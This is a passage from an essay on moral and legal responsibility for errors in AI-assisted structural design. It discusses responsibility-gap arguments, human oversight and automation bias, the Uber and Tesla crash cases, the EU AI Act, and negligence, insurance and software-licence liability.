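M2 is more vulnerable. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and that people can be responsible because they are in command. Sven Nyholm makes a similar case for machines that work under human supervision. If a person sets the machine's goals, watches how it performs and can stop it, the two are collaborating and the person is in charge, so the person is the natural one to hold responsible. This describes the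 engineer well, since she chose the tool, gave it the task and could have rejected the result. But it meets only half of what M1 requires, because being able to reject a beam gives her control over what goes on the drawing without giving her the knowledge that this beam is the wrong one.

Other critics reply that she does not need that knowledge to be responsible. A drunk driver does not know that he will hit someone, but knowing that he might is enough to make him responsible if he does. On this view, M1 requires too much knowledge. An engineer who knows that her tool gets one beam in a hundred wrong, and signs without checking, is responsible for the bad beam even though she could not have said which it was.

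Matthias rejected statistical knowledge of this kind in a footnote, writing that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible. This seems wrong, because an engineer can use an error rate to judge how carefully to check, even though it does not identify the bad beam. Danaher has a better answer, which is that it would be unfair to call people reckless for making a useful device that behaves in ways they could not reasonably have expected. Every driver knowingly takes some risk, and a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has done nothing wrong. The appeal to risk therefore establishes responsibility only when the risk was unreasonable, so it makes the gap much smaller but does not close it.

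Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also rejects the demanding view of responsibility behind M1. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can cover new technology, and concludes that there is no gap. People can ask the engineer to explain herself and do better next time without first proving what she knew, but this would not answer a bereaved family who want to know whether anyone deserves blame.

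Another response is for someone to accept responsibility for what they did not control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for an autonomous machine in advance. An engineer's seal works somewhat like this, since it covers errors she has not noticed. Accepting responsibility makes it easier to justify holding her answerable for the result, but it can't make her blameworthy for something she could not have prevented. Her acceptance also means less if her employer would have replaced her for refusing to sign.

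Trystan Goetze argues that the people who build AI systems are "morally entangled" with what those systems do, and that after a harm they should take responsibility even when they are not to blame, somewhat as parents do when their child breaks a neighbour's window. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, similarly argue that those involved in medical AI should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility. In construction, the supplier of a faulty tool might apologise, trace every design that the fault could have affected and help to strengthen the beams. These are good things to do, but a company that does them only out of decency may stop when they become expensive.

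The remaining critics question M4. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who fear gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would matter. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this as long as people took all reasonable precautions and could not reasonably have prevented the failure. Simpson and Müller would accept the same from AI if its makers kept failures as rare as the technology allows.

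Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the disputed question, because nobody has settled what reasonable precautions with AI are. Their reply is stronger for a new kind of weapon than for a floor beam, where codes and professional practice already describe careful work in detail. But it has some force in building too, because the professional bodies disagree about how closely an engineer must direct a program, and the surveyors' institution lets firms check samples without saying how large they should be.

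### An error anyone could find and an error nobody could

When the tool leaves out the load factors, M2 is false. The engineer could have found the error with a one-minute estimate from the drawings, and she had full control over whether she signed. She did not know that the beam was too small, but she was to blame for not knowing. If her firm gave her five hours to do fifty hours of checking, it shares the blame. In either case someone is to blame, so there is no responsibility gap.

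Suppose the floor is in a converted warehouse, and the engineer gets everything about the beam right. The beam is an IPE 360 working at 92% of its capacity. At full load, one end presses on an old concrete wall with 180 kN, the weight of about 18 tonnes. An AI tool reads radar scans of the wall and reports that it is solid. The supplier has tested the tool on thousands of walls, and the engineer has two samples drilled from the concrete near the beam, which are both sound. But there is a hollow directly under the beam's end, and the tool missed it because of an unusual pattern of steel bars in the wall. The concrete crushes, and the beam falls and injures a tenant.

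Nobody here seems to have done anything wrong. The engineer and the supplier knew the tool would occasionally miss a hollow, but they took reasonable precautions. If M1 is even roughly right, no one is to blame, and Matthias has found a gap in culpability.

Whether AI created that gap in responsibility depends on whether a human specialist would have seen the hollow in the same scan. If not, the beam would have fallen without AI too, and people would have called it an accident. If so, someone decided that no specialist needed to look, and the tenant can blame that person if the decision was unreasonable. AI has left a harm that nobody is responsible for, and that human work would have avoided, only if the decision was reasonable.

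Errors that nobody is responsible for are a narrow class, but it could grow. They are mistakes that a person doing the work would not have made and that a person carefully checking it would still miss. The most likely source is large volumes of output, such as AI valuations that a surveying firm checks only by sampling, though the firm is still responsible for the sample size it chose.

The injured tenant can still get most of what he needs when nobody is to blame. The engineer can explain what she did, and an investigator can question her. The supplier can warn everyone who has used the tool on a similar wall, and the law can require somebody to compensate him. He lacks only a person to blame, and it is doubtful that he has a right to one if everybody took proper care. So P5 holds for the missing load factors. For the hidden hollow, it is fair to hold the engineer accountable but not to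 blame her, and a licensing board would be wrong to take away her licence.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that some groups of people and AI agents cannot have a satisfactory system of accountability. In their model, a system gives each participant a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

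- Attributability: a participant has a share only if their actions affected the chance of the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome given what they did and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop, in which people and AI agents respond to one another's work. Each AI agent has a score for autonomy, found by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest score in the loop and n the number of participants in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend on the whole loop, and that no participant can foresee these with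 a probability above 1 − A. By the foreseeability bound, the shares then add up to at most:

n × (1 − A)

Completeness requires a total of 1, which is out of reach when:

A > 1 − 1/n

Suppose an engineer, a design agent and a checking agent keep revising one another's work on a building. With three participants, the threshold for A is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, nobody's share can exceed 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. Better audits would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

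The result depends heavily on the axioms, and two of them conflict even without AI. Suppose an engineer working alone and by hand skips a check, knowing that this leaves a 5% chance that a floor will fail, and the floor does fail. Completeness requires her share of the responsibility to be 1, but the foreseeability bound limits it to 0.05. No system of accountability can satisfy both, even though the case involves no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga maintain that such a system always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here the total is 0.05.

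The proof's mistake is the foreseeability bound, which limits responsibility for a harm to the probability of that harm. Someone who takes an unreasonable 5% risk with other people's lives is normally fully to blame if it goes wrong. The bound is a numerical and very strict version of M1, so anyone who thinks that knowingly taking an unreasonable risk is enough for responsibility should reject it, and the proof fails without it. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Requiring the shares to add up to less than 1 only raises the threshold.

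The theorem also exempts any arrangement in which people review the AI's output before acting and the AI does not respond to their comments, however autonomous the AI is. This exemption would cover an engineer who receives a finished design and signs it. If she approved the design in stages and sent back corrections, she would be part of a loop, but her approvals would probably keep the program's autonomy score low enough that the theorem would not apply. Under NSPE's definition of responsible charge, by contrast, an engineer may not seal work that she only reviewed at the end.

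## Human oversight, control and misplaced blame

An engineer who signs a program's design, whether in stages or all at once, is a "human in the loop", the AI policy term for a person who must approve a program's output, or can stop it, before it takes effect. P5 assumes that a person in this position has enough control over the output to be fairly blamed when it is wrong. Some do, but others can do little more than press a button.

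### Approving, monitoring and setting goals

Suppose a firm uses AI to design the floors of an office block. The firm could have the program propose one beam at a time, with an engineer approving each beam before it goes on the drawings. Or the firm could let the program work overnight and send its drawings straight to the steel fabricator, while an engineer watches a screen and can stop it. Or the engineer could set the loads, the permitted steel sections and the limit on sag in advance, and leave the program to do the rest with nobody watching.

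The engineer who approves each beam sees every output, so it is fair to blame her for a bad one if she had the time and knowledge to find the error. The engineer who monitors the program on a screen has to notice problems herself, so blaming her is fair only if there was a sign she could have recognised and enough time to act on it. The engineer who sets the goals never sees the beam. She is to blame if she entered the load of a timber deck when the drawings showed stone, but not if she entered the correct load and the program failed to use it, unless she had reason to expect that it might.

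Being involved more often does not always give a person more control. An engineer who spends a week deciding what the program may do could have more influence on the building than one who clicks "approve" 300 times. One kind of oversight can also turn into another in practice. If an engineer is supposed to approve each beam but they arrive faster than she can check them, she will start looking only for those that seem odd, which is monitoring.

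### What automation leaves for people to do

People are especially bad at monitoring. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation often leaves them with this job by default. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of a factory or cockpit as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

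Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge pointed out that making operators keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard, because operators who no longer run the process by hand lose the skill. They need more skill than usual at that moment, since something has probably gone wrong. They also lack a feel for the state of the plant. Manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to do so.

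Bainbridge's most serious irony arises when a firm installs a program because it makes better decisions than the staff, and then asks the staff to check it. They cannot do so by making the decisions again, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called checking such a program "an impossible task". Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that her ironies persisted, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

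Structural design avoids some of these problems because a drawing does not change while the engineer checks it. But this advantage depends on her firm giving her the time, and it is smaller when the program designs an unusual structure that no simple method can approximate.

Bainbridge's remedies suit design offices well. She thought that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, whereas the tool that left out the load factors gave almost no sign that it had failed. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

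### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what real control would require. They started from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" but nobody had said in detail what it was. They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone overcome by a phobia fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second.

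For automated systems, these requirements become two conditions, both of them necessary:

- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about the world.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may fairly hold those effects against them.

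Tracking depends on how a system would respond if circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A beam tool would have the same fault if it assumed a timber deck whenever the word "balcony" appeared on a drawing. It would size most brackets correctly but would not respond when an architect changed the deck to stone. However, the system that has to do the tracking includes the people who work with the tool, so an engineer who always checked the load against the deck would make up for the fault.

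Tracing allows responsibility to rest on an earlier decision. For example, a pilot should check before flying whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to in an emergency. If he skips a check he could have made, he is responsible for what follows. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the people who designed or maintained the aircraft. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult.

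An engineer who signs two hundred AI-generated sheets of structural drawings in eight hours, without a break, has 2.4 minutes for each sheet. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the whole set needs more than 33 hours. If each sheet independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, there is about an 87% chance of at least one in the set.

Tracking fails here unless another part of the process catches the errors her check was meant to catch. In 2.4 minutes she could notice an absurd beam size, but probably not a load without its safety factors. If that mistake had made a beam too small, she would probably have signed the sheet anyway.

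The engineer meets half of the tracing condition. Her seal is on every sheet, so she knows people will hold her responsible, but she may not know how the tool tends to go wrong. The supplier's developers could be in the opposite position, knowing the tool's weaknesses and assuming she will deal with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. They conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

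That conclusion seems too generous to the engineer. It would be unfair to blame her for missing a particular error, since nobody could have found them all in the time she had. But she knew how long a check takes, and if she was free to refuse, it is fair to blame her for signing. If a director set the schedule and made it clear that she would lose her job if she refused, much of the blame is his.

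Neither condition requires a person to approve every output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system from a distance, and suggest simplifying its surroundings as well as improving the machine, for example by giving automated cars lanes without cyclists. A firm could restrict its tool to rectangular floors with ordinary office loads, test it on hundreds of designs with known answers, and send everything unusual to an engineer. She might then have more control when signing two hundred of the tool's sheets in a day than when reviewing an untested tool's sheets more slowly, though a licensing board could still object that she had not directed the work. The theory's main weakness is that it does not specify how reliably a system must respond. People have to choose a threshold for each purpose, and those who choose differently will disagree about who was in control.

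### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error, not the errors of the people who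 designed the control room or the managers who put off repairs.

Elish also gives an example in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error. The technicians could have known about the overdoses only from patients who felt pain. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

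Her idea helps people look for misplaced blame, but it cannot show that the blame in a particular case is misplaced. Whether it is depends on what the person could have done, which is hard to judge even in well-documented cases.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

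The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The car was then 100 metres away, travelling at about 40 mph, and an attentive driver could have stopped in less than half that distance. The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have stopped the car, but Uber's software disabled it whenever the car was driving itself.

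The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the collision. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. A commentary on the website Visual Expert calls it surprising that the NTSB accepts that people monitor reliable machines very badly, yet still named the driver's lapse as the cause.

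Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Elish wrote before the charge, and the outcome partly fits her description. The safety driver was the only person a court punished, although Uber had disabled the emergency braking and, some months earlier, cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Some of the blame was fair, because she had a brake, a steering wheel and a clear duty, and looking at a phone throughout a trip is worse than losing concentration after half an hour of watching an empty road. But it seems unfair that nobody at the company faced a charge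 for giving one person a job that people do badly, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier, and then failing to make sure that she was doing it.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that helps with driving but needs the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The Tesla ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

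Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* sets out the evidence against each side. McGee was pressing the accelerator in a 45 mph zone, on a kind of road where Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot. In the three months he had owned the car, he had ignored its warnings to pay attention so often that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times, including once on that drive. But he could get it back just by shifting into park and then back into drive, and Tesla had not blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. In 2016, the company had also released a video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

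Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a company that markets a system as autonomous implicitly promises that it can run reliably without sustained oversight. If so, Tesla made this promise in its advertising and contradicted it in its instructions.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims' side. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

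Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame. She refused in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her conclusion that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. Tesla then took the case to a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of such recklessness. It warns that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if offering one exposes them to claims that they should have offered more. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out. Failing that, they want punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's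 share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

McGee did not become a moral crumple zone. The jury gave him twice Tesla's share of the responsibility, which seems about right for a man who had ignored so many warnings, but it still held Tesla responsible for making it easy for him to be inattentive. The outcome differed from Tempe partly because a civil jury can divide fault by percentages, while a criminal court must either convict a defendant or not. The trial also came six years after the crash, which fits Elish's view that misplaced blame is most likely soon after an accident. But this is one verdict, and the appeals court may reverse it. A different jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking.

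An engineer would be in a position like McGee's if a supplier advertised its beam tool as needing no checks but told customers in its terms of use to check everything. She would be at fault for believing the advertisement, and so would the supplier for publishing it.

### When oversight rules protect a bad system

Rules that require human oversight can make a bad program easier to justify. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that they had two flaws. First, they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly. Second, governments could use the nominal human oversight to defend adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and could blame front-line staff when something went wrong. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*,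 cites Green's experiments with Yiling Chen among the evidence that an algorithm can change how people weigh evidence even when they remain formally responsible for the decision.

The same could happen in a design office. A director who would otherwise reject a tool that gets one sheet in a hundred wrong might buy it because an engineer signs every sheet. Her signature adds little protection, though, when she has only 2.4 minutes to check each sheet.

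Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. A design firm could gather that evidence by planting errors in finished sheets and counting how many its engineers find. It should probably run this as a separate test, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a machine if its failure rate were artificially raised to keep them alert.

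The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price think lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what the person is for. In 2023 they described nine possible roles. The person may correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, slow the process down, or bear the liability. The person may also link the system to its users, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or just show that a human was involved.

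Correcting a system's errors takes expertise and time, stopping the system takes an alarm and a switch, and bearing liability takes only money or insurance. An engineer who seals drawings is meant to correct errors and to bear responsibility for any that remain. If her workload grows until she can no longer correct anything, she is still responsible for the errors, and her employer has created a moral crumple zone even if no accident has happened yet.

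### What effective oversight needs

Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures come from bad arrangements, and that a person with enough time, competence, authority and information can oversee a system effectively. European law requires most of this. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

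Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires that the system enable its overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when it gives recommendations for decisions that people will make. This is a weak requirement, because people can know that a program may be wrong and still follow it, as the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment did. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers miss. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time, although the support that Article 26 requires might include it.

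These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has delayed them. Medsker and Virmani expect meaningful enforcement in 2027–2028. Under the package, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety laws, such as lifts. A tool that designs floor beams is probably in neither group. The list covers the operation of some infrastructure, including water and electricity supplies, but not the design of ordinary buildings.

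A design firm could still use Article 14 as a model. It could give the engineer a week instead of a day to check her two hundred sheets, have the tool print the loads and safety factors on every sheet, and let her send back any sheet without having to justify the delay. If she then signed a sheet with the factors missing, it would be fair to blame her.

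## Who is legally liable when an AI-assisted design is wrong

Someone hurt by a failed beam needs compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame. Suppose the beam designed without load factors is in an office building in England. Twelve years after the building opens, a company rents the floor above the beam and fills a storeroom with boxes of paper. The variable load on the beam reaches 80 kN/m, although the design allowed for only 50 kN/m. The beam gives way, and a visitor underneath breaks a leg.

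The visitor's lawyers have to show that the engineer's error made a difference. With the permanent load of 40 kN/m, the moment was:

M = (40 + 80) × 4² / 8 = 240 kNm

The IPE 330 on her drawing can resist about 221 kNm, so it failed. The IPE 360 that she should have specified can resist about 280 kNm and would have held. Her error was therefore a cause of the injury, and so was the overloading. If the boxes had weighed 110 kN/m, the moment would have been 300 kNm and either beam would have failed. The visitor could then have claimed against the company that overloaded the floor, but probably not against the engineer. (Real steel is usually a little stronger than its grade promises, so an expert would test a piece of the beam before relying on these figures.)

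### Negligence and the standard of care

The visitor has no contract with the engineer, so he would sue for negligence. Under English law, he must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that her work fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. The duty is rarely in doubt when a design injures somebody. The standard of care is the skill and care that a reasonably competent structural engineer would use in the same circumstances, and American states apply much the same test. An engineer who makes a reasonable judgement that turns out to be wrong has not been negligent.

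Leaving out the load factors is not a matter of judgement, because the Eurocodes require them. For harder cases, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. By this test, skipping the earlier beam check, which cost £20 and was worth £180, would be negligent. A court counts the whole loss, even if the engineer would bear very little of it. American courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and in cases about professionals they usually give more weight to what competent peers do.

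The tool's mistake is not in itself a defence for the engineer, because the visitor's complaint is that she signed a calculation without checking its loads. Her reliance on the tool matters only as evidence of how careful she was. In the converted warehouse, where the scanning tool missed a hollow in the wall, she would have a good defence, because a competent colleague would probably have checked no more than she did.

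American practitioners see the law the same way. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report for American engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, clients, lawyers and insurers. The lawyers and insurers said that firms become liable by failing to take reasonable care, and that an AI error becomes a legal problem only when it influences a decision without proper review. The institute chose its interviewees for their experience and does not present their agreement as representative of the profession. It also acknowledges that lawyers are still working out many of the answers.

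The outcome of such a case could depend on the firm's records. Naser (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, imagines two American engineers who use machine learning to design identical steel connections. One keeps hand calculations, explains every change to the program's recommendations and states the limits within which the program is valid. The other copies the results from a supplier's website, makes a few spot checks and cites the supplier's claim of 95% reliability. Naser argues that the first engineer would face an ordinary negligence claim, while someone suing the second could also argue that the design was a defective product, for which liability doesn't depend on fault. He cites no cases, and American courts have generally treated engineering design as a service rather than a product. Good records would still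 help the first engineer even if no court accepts the product argument.

### Rulings on blaming the AI

Companies outside engineering have already tried to avoid responsibility for what their AI told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, heard the claim of a passenger who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that he could apply for the discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as the computer security expert Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026). The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, but its decisions do not bind other courts, even in Canada.

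A German ruling on Google went further. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted a preliminary injunction that prohibits Google from repeating most of these statements. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that German law normally makes a search engine responsible for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

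PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons. The summaries had their own wording and structure, and they made connections found in none of the sources they cited. The publishers could not have sued the people who wrote those sources, who had never made the false claims. Google argued that informed users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that readers may take a self-contained answer at face value, and that the feature would be much less useful if they had to verify every answer. The publishers lost on two of the disputed statements, and Google has to pay 80% of the court fees.

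Google said in June that it would appeal, and no decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. German courts disagree about Google's liability. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, a Berlin court decided in early June, in a different context, that AI Overviews are just another form of search result. In September a court in Aachen agreed with the Munich court. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and that Google refused to act when he complained.

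These rulings would help the visitor if the engineer's firm blamed its tool. They would help the firm much less to recover its money from the supplier, because an engineer has a professional duty to check what the tool produces, while the Canadian passenger and the German readers had no such duty to check what they read. The Munich court's point about usefulness could still count against a supplier that sells a beam tool as a way to save time and then tells its customers to check everything.

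### When the standard of care could require AI

The Aachen court also faulted Google for not checking the story about the doctor, which it said Google could easily have done by entering his objections into its own AI. According to the court, the AI would have identified the statements as false.

Engineers could face similar criticism. The ACEC Research Institute warns that, as AI becomes more common, people may ask in disputes why a firm did not use it to review a design. The best-known American precedent for such a question is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Learned Hand, who also wrote this judgment, held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

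Suppose an AI review of a building's calculations costs £50 and has a 1% chance of finding an error that would cost £20,000. The expected benefit is £200, so under Hand's formula it would be negligent not to run the review. But the real cost could be much higher, because an engineer has to investigate every false alarm. If the program raises 20 false alarms and each takes her ten minutes, her time costs another £400, and the review costs more than its expected benefit.

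Professional custom would also protect an engineer who doesn't use AI, at least for a while. A claimant who says that a competent engineer would have used AI needs evidence that competent engineers do so, and few claimants could produce it today. That evidence will be easier to find as more firms adopt these tools. One engineer could then breach the standard of care by accepting an AI design without checking it, and another by checking a design by hand without AI. The two results would be consistent, since the standard concerns the care an engineer takes and has never depended on which tools she uses.

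### The firm and its insurer

The visitor would probably claim against the engineer's firm, which is liable for her negligence under English law and has insurance and more money than she does. P5 says it is fair to hold the individual professional responsible, but the engineer here may pay nothing. Her professional body could still discipline her.

Suppose a court awards the visitor £200,000 and the firm's policy requires the firm to pay the first £10,000 of any claim. The insurer pays the other £190,000. It can then ask the company that overloaded the floor for a contribution, because English law lets a party that has paid for an injury recover part of the cost from others who are also liable for it. The visitor doesn't have to wait for the insurer and the company to settle how much each should pay.

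Whether insurance covers an error in an AI-assisted design depends on the policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Claims about design errors usually fall under professional liability insurance instead, so these exclusions should affect engineering firms less than many other businesses. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI. It applies to several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It is unclear how many engineering firms have such an exclusion in their policies.

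Even an exclusion that an insurer adds years later could affect work done today. Professional liability policies in Britain and the United States generally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work. The engineer could design a beam while her firm is covered and find, when the beam fails twelve years later, that the current policy excludes AI. The visitor might then win his case against a firm that cannot pay. The ACEC Research Institute advises American firms to review their cover as they use more AI. Naser adds that professional liability and product liability insurance have different terms, so a firm could also have trouble with its insurer if a court treated its design as a product.

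### Why claims against the supplier are hard

Once the insurer has paid the visitor, it can normally take over the firm's rights against the company that supplied the tool. Those rights come mainly from the software licence, which the supplier wrote. The licence might state that the tool is not fit for any particular purpose, require a professional to check every result, and cap the supplier's liability at one year's fee. If the fee is £3,000, the insurer can recover at most 1.5% of the £200,000.

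Courts have reached different conclusions about such caps. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a fault in a construction company's bidding software made its bid for a hospital project about $1.95 million too low. Washington State's Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited the supplier's liability to the price of the software. English courts can strike out a cap in a supplier's standard terms if it is unreasonable. They did so in *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), where faulty software overstated a council's population and led it to set a local tax too low. The council lost about £1.3 million, and the contract limited the supplier's liability to £100,000. An American supplier could try to avoid the English rule by choosing another country's law to govern its licence.

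The visitor never agreed to the licence, so the cap doesn't limit what he can claim from the supplier directly. But he would have to prove that its developers had been careless, which is hard from outside the company. The supplier may have replaced the model several times in twelve years, and even the original model might not repeat the error when an expert gives it the same drawings. The supplier would also argue that it was entitled to expect a qualified engineer to check the result. American drug companies have a similar defence, which lets them meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor.

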